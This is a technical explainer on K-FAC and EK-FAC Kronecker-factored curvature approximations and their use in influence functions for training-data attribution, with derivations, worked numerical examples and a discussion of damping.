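# K-FAC and EK-FAC: Kronecker-factored curvature for training-data attribution

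## Why influence functions need an approximation to curvature

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) and its eigenvalue-corrected variant (EK-FAC) approximate a neural network's curvature matrix, the table of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves as the weights change. K-FAC dates from 2015 and EK-FAC from 2018. Both were designed to speed up training, but they are now also used for training-data attribution, which means tracing a model's output back to the training examples that influenced it.

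Influence functions connect the two uses. They come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. An influence function estimates how a measured behaviour of a model would change if one training example were given slightly more weight or removed from the training set. The estimate requires no retraining, but it needs the inverse of the curvature matrix. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reports such estimates for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The curvature matrix of a model that size is too large to store, so the paper approximates it with EK-FAC.

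### From one reweighted example to a score

Let the training set hold $N$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_N$, let $\theta$ be the vector of all $D$ parameters, and let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss on one example. In the classical setting, training ends at the parameters $\theta^\star$ that minimise the average loss

$$C(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta).$$

Now give one example $z_m$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimiser moves and becomes a function of $\epsilon$:

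$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; C(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m, \theta).$$

Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ adds a second copy of $z_m$, and $\epsilon = -1/N$ deletes it. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small $\epsilon$ the following stationarity condition holds:

$$\nabla C(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, get the parameter change by differentiating this condition with respect to $\epsilon$. The first term yields $H\, d\theta/d\epsilon$, where $H = \nabla^2 C(\theta^\star)$ is the Hessian, the $D \times D$ matrix of second derivatives. The second term yields $\nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star)$ plus a piece multiplied by $\epsilon$, which drops out at $\epsilon = 0$. Solving for the derivative gives

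$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star), \qquad \theta(-\tfrac{1}{N}) - \theta^\star \approx \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star).$$

As a small example, suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 under the loss $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$. The minimiser is the mean, 4, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient at $z = 10$ is $4 - 10 = -6$, so the formula estimates that deleting the 10 changes $\theta$ by $-6/5 = -1.2$. The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the true change is $-1.5$. The difference is linearisation error, because the formula extrapolates from $\epsilon = 0$ to $\epsilon = -1/5$ using the slope at $\epsilon = 0$. With thousands of data points, the two answers would be nearly equal.

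A shift in billions of parameters is hard to interpret, so in practice one picks a measurable quantity $f(\theta)$, such as the loss on a query (the test input, or the model's output on it, whose behaviour one wants to attribute). By the chain rule, the change in $f$ is the gradient of $f$ times the parameter change. Without the constant factor $1/N$, that is the influence score:

$$\tau(z_m) = \nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star).$$

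If $f$ is the query's loss, a positive score means that deleting $z_m$ would raise that loss, so the example was helping. Sign conventions differ across the literature. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* scores the addition of an example instead of its deletion, which flips the sign, and measures a completion's log-probability instead of its loss, which flips the sign back, so the scores are the same.

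It helps to see what the middle factor does. Without it, the score would be a plain dot product of two gradients. Let $u_k$ be the eigenvectors of $H$ and $\sigma_k$ its eigenvalues. Then

$$\tau(z_m) = \sum_k \frac{(u_k^\top \nabla f)\,(u_k^\top \nabla L)}{\sigma_k}.$$

The rest of the training data strongly constrains the parameters along a direction of high curvature, and the large $\sigma_k$ reduces that direction's contribution to the score. Flat directions count for more. An approximation to $H$ that gets small eigenvalues wrong can therefore distort the score badly, since the score depends on their reciprocals.

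### A matrix with one row per parameter

A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. The second derivatives of the loss with respect to those weights form a million-by-million matrix, whose $10^{12}$ entries take up four terabytes at four bytes each. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the full Hessian has about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries and takes up about eleven billion terabytes. Inverting it is even less practical, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of parameters, $D$. At $10^{18}$ operations per second, $D^3$ operations would take more than four million years.

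The score requires only the product of the inverse Hessian and a single vector, called the inverse-Hessian-vector product or iHVP. Since $H$ is symmetric, one can apply the inverse to the query gradient first and then take a dot product with each training gradient, so the computationally intensive solve happens only once per query. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, point out that this order takes less computation because there are usually far fewer queries than training examples.

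### Why the damped Gauss-Newton matrix replaces the Hessian

The Hessian of a trained network would be hard to use even if it fitted in memory. Large networks have more parameters than the data can determine, so many settings fit equally well, some eigenvalues are zero, and the Hessian has no inverse. Engineers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, partly to save money and partly to avoid overfitting. Away from a minimum, some eigenvalues can be negative, and the derivation above no longer applies because it assumes the gradient is zero.

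The usual repair starts by splitting the Hessian in two. Write $\hat y_i$ for the network's outputs on example $i$ (in a classifier, the scores that enter the softmax), $J_i$ for the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the parameters, and $g_i$ and $H^{\text{out}}_i$ for the gradient and Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. The chain rule then gives

$$H = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i J_i^\top H^{\text{out}}_i J_i}_{G} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_k [g_i]_k\, \nabla^2_\theta\, \hat y_{i,k}}_{R}.$$

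$G$ is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN). It is the Hessian we would get by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the current weights and leaving the loss function unchanged. For any direction $v$, $v^\top G v$ is an average of terms $(J_i v)^\top H^{\text{out}}_i (J_i v)$, each of which is at least zero if the loss is convex in the outputs. Squared error and cross-entropy both are, so $G$ has no negative eigenvalues. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) adds that contributions to $G$ from different examples cannot cancel, so a subset of the data gives a steadier estimate of $G$ than of $H$.

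Dropping $R$ loses very little if the network fits every training example almost perfectly, because every $g_i$ is then close to zero. In networks built from ReLU units, whose activation function consists of two straight pieces, $H$ and $G$ agree within each layer. This suits K-FAC, which keeps only the curvature within each layer. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* makes the stronger claim that $H$ and $G$ coincide for these networks wherever $H$ exists. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample, the two-weight network $w_2\,\text{ReLU}(w_1 x)$, whose second derivative with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ together is not zero. For other activations, dropping $R$ can discard real information. Hong and colleagues warn that the preference for $G$ comes from optimization, where numerical stability matters most, and need not carry over to influence functions.

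$G$ can still have zero eigenvalues. Damping removes them: one adds a positive constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue, which amounts to replacing $G$ with $G + \lambda I$. Each direction of the score then has $\sigma_k + \lambda$ in the denominator. Directions with $\sigma_k$ far above $\lambda$ hardly notice, while those far below it all end up with nearly the same weight, $1/\lambda$. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore changes the scores, and a later section covers how people set it. The working formula is

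$$\tau(z_m) = \nabla f(\theta^s)^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} \nabla L(z_m, \theta^s),$$

where $\theta^s$ stands for the weights at which training actually stopped.

### Sampled labels and true labels

K-FAC estimates $G$ from gradients alone, through an identity that links $G$ to the Fisher information matrix. Here a label is what the model has to predict, such as a class or the next token. The Fisher matrix is an average of products of gradients, with labels $\hat y$ drawn from the model's own predictions:

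$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p(\cdot \mid x, \theta)}\!\left[\nabla \log p(\hat y \mid x, \theta)\, \nabla \log p(\hat y \mid x, \theta)^\top\right].$$

For squared error and for softmax with cross-entropy, $F = G$. In the softmax case, if $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_{\hat y}$ has a 1 at the sampled class and zeros elsewhere, the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs is $p - e_{\hat y}$. The expected outer product of this vector with itself is $\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, which is $H^{\text{out}}$. Multiplying by the Jacobian on both sides gives $G$.

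A gradient computed with a label sampled from the model's predictions is called a pseudo-gradient. For a language model, the context comes from the training text and only the next token is sampled. Using the true labels instead gives the empirical Fisher, which requires only gradients that training already computes. However, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that the empirical Fisher need not resemble curvature. As a model fits its training data, the gradients on the true labels go to zero, and so does the empirical Fisher, while the Hessian generally does not.

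Suppose a two-class model with a single output gives the correct class a probability of 0.99. The gradient on the true label has size 0.01, so the example contributes a squared gradient of 0.0001 to the empirical Fisher. If the label is instead sampled from the model, it is wrong one time in a hundred, with a gradient of size 0.99, and the expected squared gradient is 0.0099. The empirical Fisher therefore understates this example's contribution by a factor of 99. The examples the model has learned best contribute almost nothing to the empirical Fisher, and rescaling the whole matrix cannot correct this because the factor varies between examples. At a probability of 0.9, it is only 9.

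Estimating the right matrix, $F$, takes almost no more computation than the empirical version, because one sampled label per example gives an unbiased estimate. But Kunstner and colleagues found that third parties had re-implemented K-FAC with true labels, so it is worth checking whether an implementation computes its gradients with sampled or true labels.

### Two routes to the product

One family of methods solves for the iHVP step by step. LiSSA, the solver that Koh and Liang used, starts from $r_0 = v$ and repeats

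$$r_j = v + \left(I - \alpha(\tilde G + \lambda I)\right) r_{j-1},$$

where $\tilde G$ is an estimate of $G$ from a small batch of data. This is the matrix version of summing a geometric series. With exact $G$ and a step size $\alpha$ below $1/(\sigma_{\max} + \lambda)$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $G$, $\alpha r_j$ converges to $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}v$. The code never forms $G$, because multiplying a vector by it costs about as much as a gradient or two. The weakness is speed. Along each eigenvector a step shrinks the remaining error by a factor of $1 - \alpha(\sigma_k + \lambda)$, so with $\alpha(\sigma_k + \lambda) = 0.001$ a thousand steps still leave 37% of it. Stopping early has the effect of additional damping, and every new query starts again from scratch.

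K-FAC and EK-FAC belong to the other family, structured approximations. They replace $G$ with a matrix of a special form that one fits once per model and can then invert with little computation for each query. Wang and colleagues note that this introduces bias because, unlike an iterative solver, EK-FAC on its own does not approach the exact iHVP as one uses more computation.

### Two yardsticks for a score

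The obvious test of an influence score is to delete the example, retrain, and compare the actual change with the predicted one. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, ran that comparison and separated the mismatch into its sources. Some of it was error from linearisation and an inexact solver, but most came from three differences in what the two procedures measure. First, retraining starts from the initial weights, whereas the formula describes a change around the final ones. Second, the damping term in the formula keeps the weights near their final values. Third, if the network had not finished training, retraining also continues its earlier progress, which is unrelated to the deleted example.

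They therefore defined a target that keeps to the same terms as the formula, the proximal Bregman response function or PBRF. Start at the trained weights $\theta^s$ and minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_i\big(\hat y_i(\theta), \hat y_i(\theta^s)\big) + \epsilon\, L(z_m, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2.$$

$D_i$ is the Bregman divergence of the loss, which is the loss at the new outputs minus its linear extrapolation from the old ones. For squared error (with the factor ½), it is half the squared distance between the old and new outputs. For cross-entropy, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions. So the first term penalises changes in the network's predictions on the training set, the middle term adds or removes the example, and the last term penalises changes in the weights.

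At $\epsilon = 0$ the trained weights minimise this objective exactly, even if training had not converged. The gradient of $D_i$ with respect to the outputs is zero there, so the residual $R$ disappears and the Hessian of the objective is $G + \lambda I$. Repeating the earlier derivation gives the damped formula. *Steering by Influence* (2026) presents that formula as the exact influence for the PBRF rather than an approximation to the classical influence. This is correct for the derivative at $\epsilon = 0$, but a full deletion is a finite step, so some linearisation error remains, as it did with the five numbers above.

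On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues compared LiSSA estimates for five networks with both the PBRF and retraining from the original initial weights. They deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and recorded the change in test loss. Pearson correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF and from −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining. Correlations based on 20 points are noisy, and the network at −0.55 had a rank correlation of 0.01, so the negative values probably indicate no relationship rather than a reversed one. The difference between the two targets is too large for noise to explain.

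Agreement with the PBRF shows that the damped formula has been computed accurately, but not that the formula predicts the results of training. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* states that its evaluation does not address this second question. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) define in *TRAK*, does. To compute it, one draws many random subsets of the training data, each holding the same fraction of the examples, and trains a new model on each. For a given query, one predicts each model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset, where a positive score means the example raises the output. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over queries. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough to estimate it. Because the LDS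 depends only on the ordering of the outputs, multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change it.

A perfect iHVP can thus match the PBRF closely and still give a mediocre LDS, because the PBRF concerns one example and the neighbourhood of one set of weights, while the LDS involves dropping a sizeable share of the data at once. Bae and colleagues saw linearisation error rise sharply as they removed more examples. Fresh training runs can also settle on different solutions, or fail to develop some internal structure that the original run developed, and nothing computed at the final weights of a single run reflects that. Random seeds add variation that no score could predict. Conversely, scores can get a high LDS without any curvature matrix if they are fitted by regression to the outputs of thousands of retrained models, as in an earlier method called datamodels.

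### Kronecker products

The special form that K-FAC relies on is the Kronecker product. $A \otimes S$ is the matrix one gets by replacing each entry of $A$ with that entry times the whole of $S$. For example,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad S = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A \otimes S = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 3 & 0 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

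Kronecker products multiply factor by factor, $(A \otimes S)(B \otimes T) = AB \otimes ST$. Putting $B = A^{-1}$ and $T = S^{-1}$ makes the right-hand side the identity matrix, and therefore

$$(A \otimes S)^{-1} = A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}.$$

Inverting the large matrix takes no more than inverting the two small ones.

There is no need to build the large matrix in order to apply it, either. Let $V$ be a matrix with the shape of a layer's weights, one row per output and one column per input, and let $\text{vec}(V)$ be the vector that stacks its columns. Then

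$$(A \otimes S)\,\text{vec}(V) = \text{vec}(S V A^\top).$$

Take $V$ with rows $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$, so that $\text{vec}(V) = (1, 2, 0, 1)$. Multiplying this vector by the four-by-four matrix above gives $(6, 5, 3, 3)$. The small products give a matrix with rows $(6, 3)$ and $(5, 3)$, and stacking its columns gives the same vector. For symmetric factors, the two rules combine into $(A \otimes S)^{-1}\text{vec}(V) = \text{vec}(S^{-1} V A^{-1})$, which computes the iHVP with two small matrix products. In the layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two factors with a million entries each replace a matrix with $10^{12}$ entries.

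With damping, the matrix to invert becomes $A \otimes S + \lambda I$, which is in general no longer a single Kronecker product, so its inverse does not split into two small ones. But its eigenvectors can still be built from those of $A$ and $S$. If $u$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $a$, and $w$ is an eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $s$, then $u \otimes w$ is an eigenvector of $A \otimes S$ with eigenvalue $as$. Adding $\lambda I$ changes the eigenvalue to $as + \lambda$ and keeps the same eigenvector. To apply the damped inverse to a gradient, one can therefore rotate the gradient into these directions, divide each coordinate by its own $as + \lambda$, and rotate back, all with matrices the size of $A$ and $S$.

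## K-FAC: one block per layer and two small matrices per block

In *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, Martens and Grosse (2015) used these properties of Kronecker products to train networks faster. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, combines the gradient on a small batch of data with the previous step to get the next one. It needs many steps because it ignores curvature. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse Fisher matrix before taking a step, which lengthens the step along flat directions and shortens it along steep ones. The product of the inverse Fisher matrix and the gradient is the same kind of product as the iHVP in an influence function, so an efficient way to compute it is useful for both.

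The strongest curvature-based method at the time was Hessian-free optimization, which Martens had introduced in 2010. By Martens and Grosse's account, it needed around a hundred updates on problems where methods with a diagonal curvature matrix needed ten thousand or more. But each update ran an iterative solver for up to hundreds of rounds, and each round took about as much computation as a gradient. The curvature estimate also had to stay fixed while the solver ran, so it came from a single batch. Martens and Grosse wanted a matrix that they could invert directly and keep refining with new batches, and whose size didn't grow with the amount of data. Heskes had proposed an approximation similar to K-FAC's in 2000. Martens and Grosse credit K-FAC's better performance to their additions, such as damping that adapts during training.

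Martens and Grosse tested K-FAC on three deep autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct it. K-FAC made orders of magnitude more progress per update than a tuned version of gradient descent with momentum, and it also reduced the training error much faster in elapsed time. The two methods differed in more than their use of curvature. K-FAC used batches that grew from 1,000 images to the whole training set over 500 updates, while the baseline did best with batches of 250 or 500. Without a form of momentum designed for it, K-FAC was not significantly faster than the baseline.

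### Deriving the block for one layer

A layer with input vector $a$ and weight matrix $W$ computes pre-activations $h = Wa$, which enter the activation function. If the layer has biases, $a$ contains an extra entry fixed at 1. Let $\delta$ be the pseudo-gradient of the loss with respect to $h$.

The weight $W_{ki}$ affects the loss only through $h_k$, and $h_k$ changes by $a_i$ per unit of change in $W_{ki}$. The derivative for that weight is therefore $\delta_k a_i$. Collected into a matrix, these derivatives form the outer product $\delta a^\top$, and stacking its columns gives $\text{vec}(\delta a^\top) = a \otimes \delta$. The layer's block of the Fisher matrix, which for the usual losses equals its block of $G$, is the average outer product of this vector with itself:

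$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[(a \otimes \delta)(a \otimes \delta)^\top\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes \delta\delta^\top\big].$$

The average runs over training inputs and sampled labels. So far this involves no approximation, provided the layer is applied once per example. (A later section deals with weights that a network reuses across tokens or pixels.)

Each example contributes a Kronecker product, but a sum of Kronecker products is generally not one itself, so the cheap inversion rule does not apply to $G_\ell$. K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

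$$G_\ell \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top].$$

K-FAC also sets every block that links two different layers to zero. This is a separate choice from factoring the blocks, since one could keep exact blocks and drop only the links between layers, or keep the links and factor them too. Martens and Grosse started with the factored version of the whole matrix but knew of no efficient general way to invert it. They also built a variant whose inverse keeps the links between neighbouring layers. It made 25% to 40% more progress per update, but each update took longer, and they thought the simpler version was probably better overall.

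### Layerwise independence

For layers $i$ and $j$, the block that K-FAC drops is

$$G_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} J_i(x_n)^\top H^{\text{out}}_n J_j(x_n),$$

where $J_i$ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights of layer $i$. Suppose we move layer $i$ by a small step $v$ and layer $j$ by a small step $w$. The outputs change by $J_i v$ and $J_j w$, and $v^\top G_{ij} w$ is the average overlap between those two changes, weighted by the curvature of the loss. Setting $G_{ij}$ to zero means treating the two layers as if their effects on the predictions never reinforced or cancelled each other on average.

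In exchange, the influence score becomes a sum with one term per weight matrix. *Steering by Influence* uses this to score each example separately at every layer of a language model, so the same example can count heavily at one layer and hardly at all at another.

The theory on when these blocks are small mostly covers shallow networks. Hong and colleagues trace one argument to 2004 work on networks with one hidden layer. In that argument, the terms that couple different parts of the network contain a factor $p(1-p)$ under cross-entropy, where $p$ is a predicted probability, so they shrink as the model becomes more confident. They have no such factor under squared error. The argument is weaker than it looks for K-FAC because the diagonal blocks of $G$ contain the same kind of factor, so the coupling can shrink in absolute terms but stay just as large relative to the blocks K-FAC keeps.

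A 2025 result, which Hong and colleagues also describe, shows that the off-diagonal blocks become negligible relative to the diagonal ones as the number of output classes grows. It covers linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at random initialisation, under both squared error and cross-entropy. This is encouraging for language models, which have one class for every token in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands. But a linear model has only one layer, so at least some of the blocks in this theory must be smaller than a whole layer. The result also doesn't cover trained transformers, which have more layers and whose weights are no longer random.

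K-FAC keeps only one block of $G$ per layer, so it drops a larger share of the blocks as the network gets deeper. With two layers it drops two of the four blocks, and with eight layers it drops 56 of 64. The dropped blocks are not necessarily small, because all layers affect the same outputs.

A chain of single-number layers shows how bad this can get. Let the output be $w_L \cdots w_2 w_1 x$ and the loss be squared error with a factor of ½. Suppose every weight is 1 and $\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 1$. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is $x$, so every entry of $G$ is 1. Its only non-zero eigenvalue is $L$, in the direction where all weights increase equally. The $L-1$ directions orthogonal to it are flat, because raising one weight and lowering another by the same small amount leaves the output unchanged to first order. Keeping only the diagonal gives the identity matrix, which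 has a curvature of 1 in every direction. With ten layers, this understates the curvature in the steep direction by a factor of ten and makes the nine flat directions look curved.

Martens and Grosse respond to the general worry by arguing that the inverse matters more than the matrix. Each row of an inverse covariance matrix contains, up to scale, the coefficients of the best linear prediction of one variable from all the others. The Fisher matrix is the covariance of the pseudo-gradients. The most useful predictors of one entry of a layer's pseudo-gradient are probably the other entries from the same layer, followed by those from neighbouring layers. So the inverse could be close to block-diagonal even if the matrix itself is not.

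They saw this pattern in a small digit classifier with four hidden layers of 20 units. Dropping the links between layers approximated the factored matrix rather poorly but its inverse reasonably well. They computed the inverse with the damping used in training. Damping itself pushes an inverse towards block-diagonal form, so the match might have been worse with less of it.

Even when the true inverse looks nearly diagonal, dropping the off-diagonal entries of $G$ before inverting can be inaccurate. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the true damped inverse for the ten-layer chain has entries of about 9.0 on the diagonal and −1.0 everywhere else. Dropping the off-diagonal entries of $G$ first gives diagonal entries of 0.91 instead. The chain is an extreme case, since nine of its ten directions are flat, but large networks also have many flat directions.

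### What the factorisation requires

Inside a block, every entry of $G_\ell$ involves two inputs and two pseudo-gradients. K-FAC replaces

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j\, \delta_k \delta_l] \quad \text{with} \quad \mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]\; \mathbb{E}[\delta_k \delta_l].$$

The difference between the two is the covariance of $a_i a_j$ with $\delta_k \delta_l$. So the factorisation is exact if and only if every product of two inputs is uncorrelated with every product of two pseudo-gradients. Independence of $a$ and $\delta$ is sufficient but not necessary.

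This condition is stronger than $a$ and $\delta$ themselves being uncorrelated, which sampled labels guarantee. For any fixed input, the pseudo-gradient averages to zero over labels drawn from the model, so $\mathbb{E}[a_i \delta_k] = 0$ in every network. The size of the pseudo-gradient can still vary with the input, and the factorisation fails if that size is related to the activations.

The exact cases become clear if we average over the labels first. For a fixed input $x$,

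$$\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top \mid x] = M(x) = B(x)^\top H^{\text{out}}(x)\, B(x),$$

where $B(x)$ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to this layer's pre-activations. $M(x)$ measures how sensitive the predictions on $x$ are to changes in $h$. If it is the same for every input, it comes out of the average, and $G_\ell = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top] \otimes M = A \otimes S$ exactly.

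In a deep linear network, which has no activation functions, $B$ is the product of the later weight matrices and does not depend on $x$. With squared error, $H^{\text{out}}$ is the identity, so $M$ is constant and the factorisation is exact in every layer. The chain above is such a network, so its K-FAC error comes entirely from the links between layers. The factorisation is generally no longer exact if we switch to cross-entropy, because $H^{\text{out}}$ then varies with the predictions, or if we add ReLU units, because $B(x)$ then depends on which units are active. For a linear output layer under squared error, $B$ is the identity, so the factorisation of that layer is exact whatever activation functions the earlier layers use.

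Martens and Grosse describe the factorisation as a major approximation that is unlikely to be exact under any realistic assumptions. They write its error as

$$\kappa(a_i, a_j, \delta_k, \delta_l) + \mathbb{E}[a_i]\,\kappa(a_j, \delta_k, \delta_l) + \mathbb{E}[a_j]\,\kappa(a_i, \delta_k, \delta_l).$$

Here $\kappa$ is a cumulant, a generalisation of the mean and covariance that measures how several variables interact beyond their lower-order relationships. The three-variable term $\kappa(a_j, \delta_k, \delta_l)$, for example, is the covariance between $a_j$ and $\delta_k\delta_l$. All of these terms vanish if the activations and pseudo-gradients are jointly Gaussian, since uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent. Martens and Grosse know of no reason why real networks should be close to Gaussian. In their small digit classifier, the absolute errors summed to about 2,894, against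 an upper bound of about 4,135 computed from the cumulants. This supports the explanation of where the error comes from, but the totals alone are not enough to judge whether the error is large relative to the matrix.

A layer with two inputs and one output shows what gets lost. Suppose the output feeds a two-class prediction. On 80% of examples, $a = (1, 0)$ and the model gives one class a probability of 0.99. On the other 20%, $a = (0, 1)$ and the model gives each class a probability of 0.5. The expected squared pseudo-gradient is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of either class, so it is 0.0099 on the first group and 0.25 on the second.

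| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Exact curvature | 0.8 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.008 | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.050 |
| K-FAC | 0.8 × 0.058 ≈ 0.046 | 0.2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.012 |

The 0.058 is $S$, the average squared pseudo-gradient over all examples. K-FAC overstates the curvature for the first weight almost sixfold, understates it for the second more than fourfold, and gets their order wrong. An undamped influence score divides by these curvatures, so the first weight's contribution would be about a sixth of what it should be. The error arises because averaging discards the fact that the first input is active only when the model is confident. Here the eigenvectors are correct and only the eigenvalues are wrong, which is the kind of error EK-FAC corrects.

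Heskes found another way to interpret the approximation. For a change $\Delta W$ in the layer's weights, the quadratic form that $A \otimes S$ defines is

$$\text{vec}(\Delta W)^\top (A \otimes S)\, \text{vec}(\Delta W) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta W a)^\top S\, (\Delta W a)\big].$$

The vector $\Delta W a$ is the change in pre-activations on one example. K-FAC keeps this change exact for each example but replaces the example's own sensitivity $M(x)$ with the average sensitivity $S$. The error should therefore be largest in networks where some inputs are far more sensitive than others and also produce different activations.

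### Sizes and costs

Large language models contain layers with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs. Such a layer has about 67 million weights, and its exact block has $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ entries, or 18 petabytes at four bytes each. $A$ has $4{,}096^2 \approx 17$ million entries and $S$ has $16{,}384^2 \approx 268$ million. Together they have about 285 million entries and take up 1.1 gigabytes.

The two factors have far fewer entries than the block, but still 4.25 times as many as the layer has weights. For $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, the ratio is $(m^2 + n^2)/mn = m/n + n/m$. Its minimum is 2, when the layer is square, and it grows as the layer becomes less square. Both factors are symmetric, so only half of each needs to be stored, but this layer's factors would still take about twice as much memory as its weights.

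Under the cubic rule used for the full Hessian, inverting the two factors takes about $4.5 \times 10^{12}$ operations, nearly all of them for $S$, while inverting the exact block would take $3 \times 10^{23}$. At $10^{12}$ operations per second, the factors would take under five seconds and the exact block more than nine thousand years. Exact damping calls for an eigendecomposition, which also follows the cubic rule but takes several times longer than a matrix product of the same size. Wang and colleagues give the general scaling in terms of the total number of parameters $D$. For a fixed number of equally sized square layers, decomposing the factors takes time proportional to $D^{3/2}$ and memory proportional to $D$, compared with $D^3$ and $D^2$ for the full matrix.

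After that, applying the inverse to one gradient takes two matrix products, about $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ multiplications for this layer. Estimating the factors requires a forward pass over a sample of the data, a backward pass with sampled labels, and a running sum of $aa^\top$ and $\delta\delta^\top$. In this layer the sums need about 285 million multiplications per example, more than four times as many as the layer's forward pass. To reduce the computation during training, Martens and Grosse used only an eighth of each batch for the factors and recomputed the inverses every 20 updates. For attribution, the weights are fixed, so one estimates and inverts the factors only once.

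### Fast training is weak evidence of accurate curvature

Benzing (2022), in *Gradient Descent on Neurons and its Link to Approximate Second-Order Optimization*, tested whether K-FAC's fast training of networks implies that $A \otimes S$ is close to the true curvature, and concluded that it does not. *Large-Scale Distributed Second-Order Optimization Using Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2018) had called K-FAC an "accurate and mathematically rigorous approximation" of the Fisher matrix.

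The test compares K-FAC with exact natural gradients, which it is supposed to approximate. Exact natural gradients are feasible if the Fisher matrix comes from a small sample, because a matrix built from $n$ pseudo-gradients has rank at most $n$, and a standard identity reduces its damped inverse to the inverse of an $n \times n$ matrix. K-FAC reached a training loss 10 to 20 times lower than the exact method on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. If K-FAC's benefit came from its fidelity to curvature, the exact method should have done at least as well.

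Benzing then tested possible explanations. K-FAC normally averages its factors over many batches, but it still outperformed the exact method when he restricted it to the same data. He also cut the training set to 1,000 images and computed the gradient, the Fisher matrix and its inverse exactly. Exact natural gradients now outperformed ordinary gradient descent, as expected from theory, but K-FAC outperformed both. Ignoring the links between layers did not explain K-FAC's advantage either, because K-FAC also did better in a single-layer network, which has no such links. In a three-layer network, it outperformed a version that used exact, unfactored blocks.

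The answer turned out to be the damping. Martens and Grosse had not added $\lambda I$ to the block. They damped each factor separately, which keeps the result a single Kronecker product:

$$(A + \lambda_A I) \otimes (S + \lambda_S I) = A \otimes S + \lambda_S\, A \otimes I + \lambda_A\, I \otimes S + \lambda I, \qquad \lambda_A \lambda_S = \lambda.$$

The two middle terms are a side effect, and they are typically much larger than $\lambda I$. Suppose the eigenvalues of $A$ average 1, those of $S$ average 0.01, and $\lambda = 0.0001$. The usual rule for splitting $\lambda$ sets $\lambda_A = 0.1$ and $\lambda_S = 0.001$. In a direction where $A$ has eigenvalue 1 and $S$ has eigenvalue 0, factored damping divides the gradient by 0.0011, while the intended damping would divide it by 0.0001. When Benzing switched K-FAC to the intended damping, it trained about as fast as stochastic gradient descent.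 Martens and Grosse had noticed that factored damping often worked better than the intended damping, and called the reasons somewhat mysterious.

Benzing's explanation is that strong damping makes $S$ resemble a multiple of the identity, so its inverse hardly affects the direction of the step. This leaves multiplication by the damped inverse of $A$. Choosing the weight change that best moves the layer's pre-activations along their negative gradients gives the same step, which Benzing describes as gradient descent on neurons instead of weights. He named this optimizer FOOF. Its matrix depends only on the layer's inputs, not on the loss, so it is not a curvature matrix in the usual sense. FOOF often trained faster than K-FAC. When he removed $S$ from the updates during a K-FAC training run, they reduced the loss on the current batch at least as much as the full updates did. *Simple Linear Neuron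 Boosting* (2025) starts from boosting and arrives at a closely related algorithm, which it also relates to FOOF.

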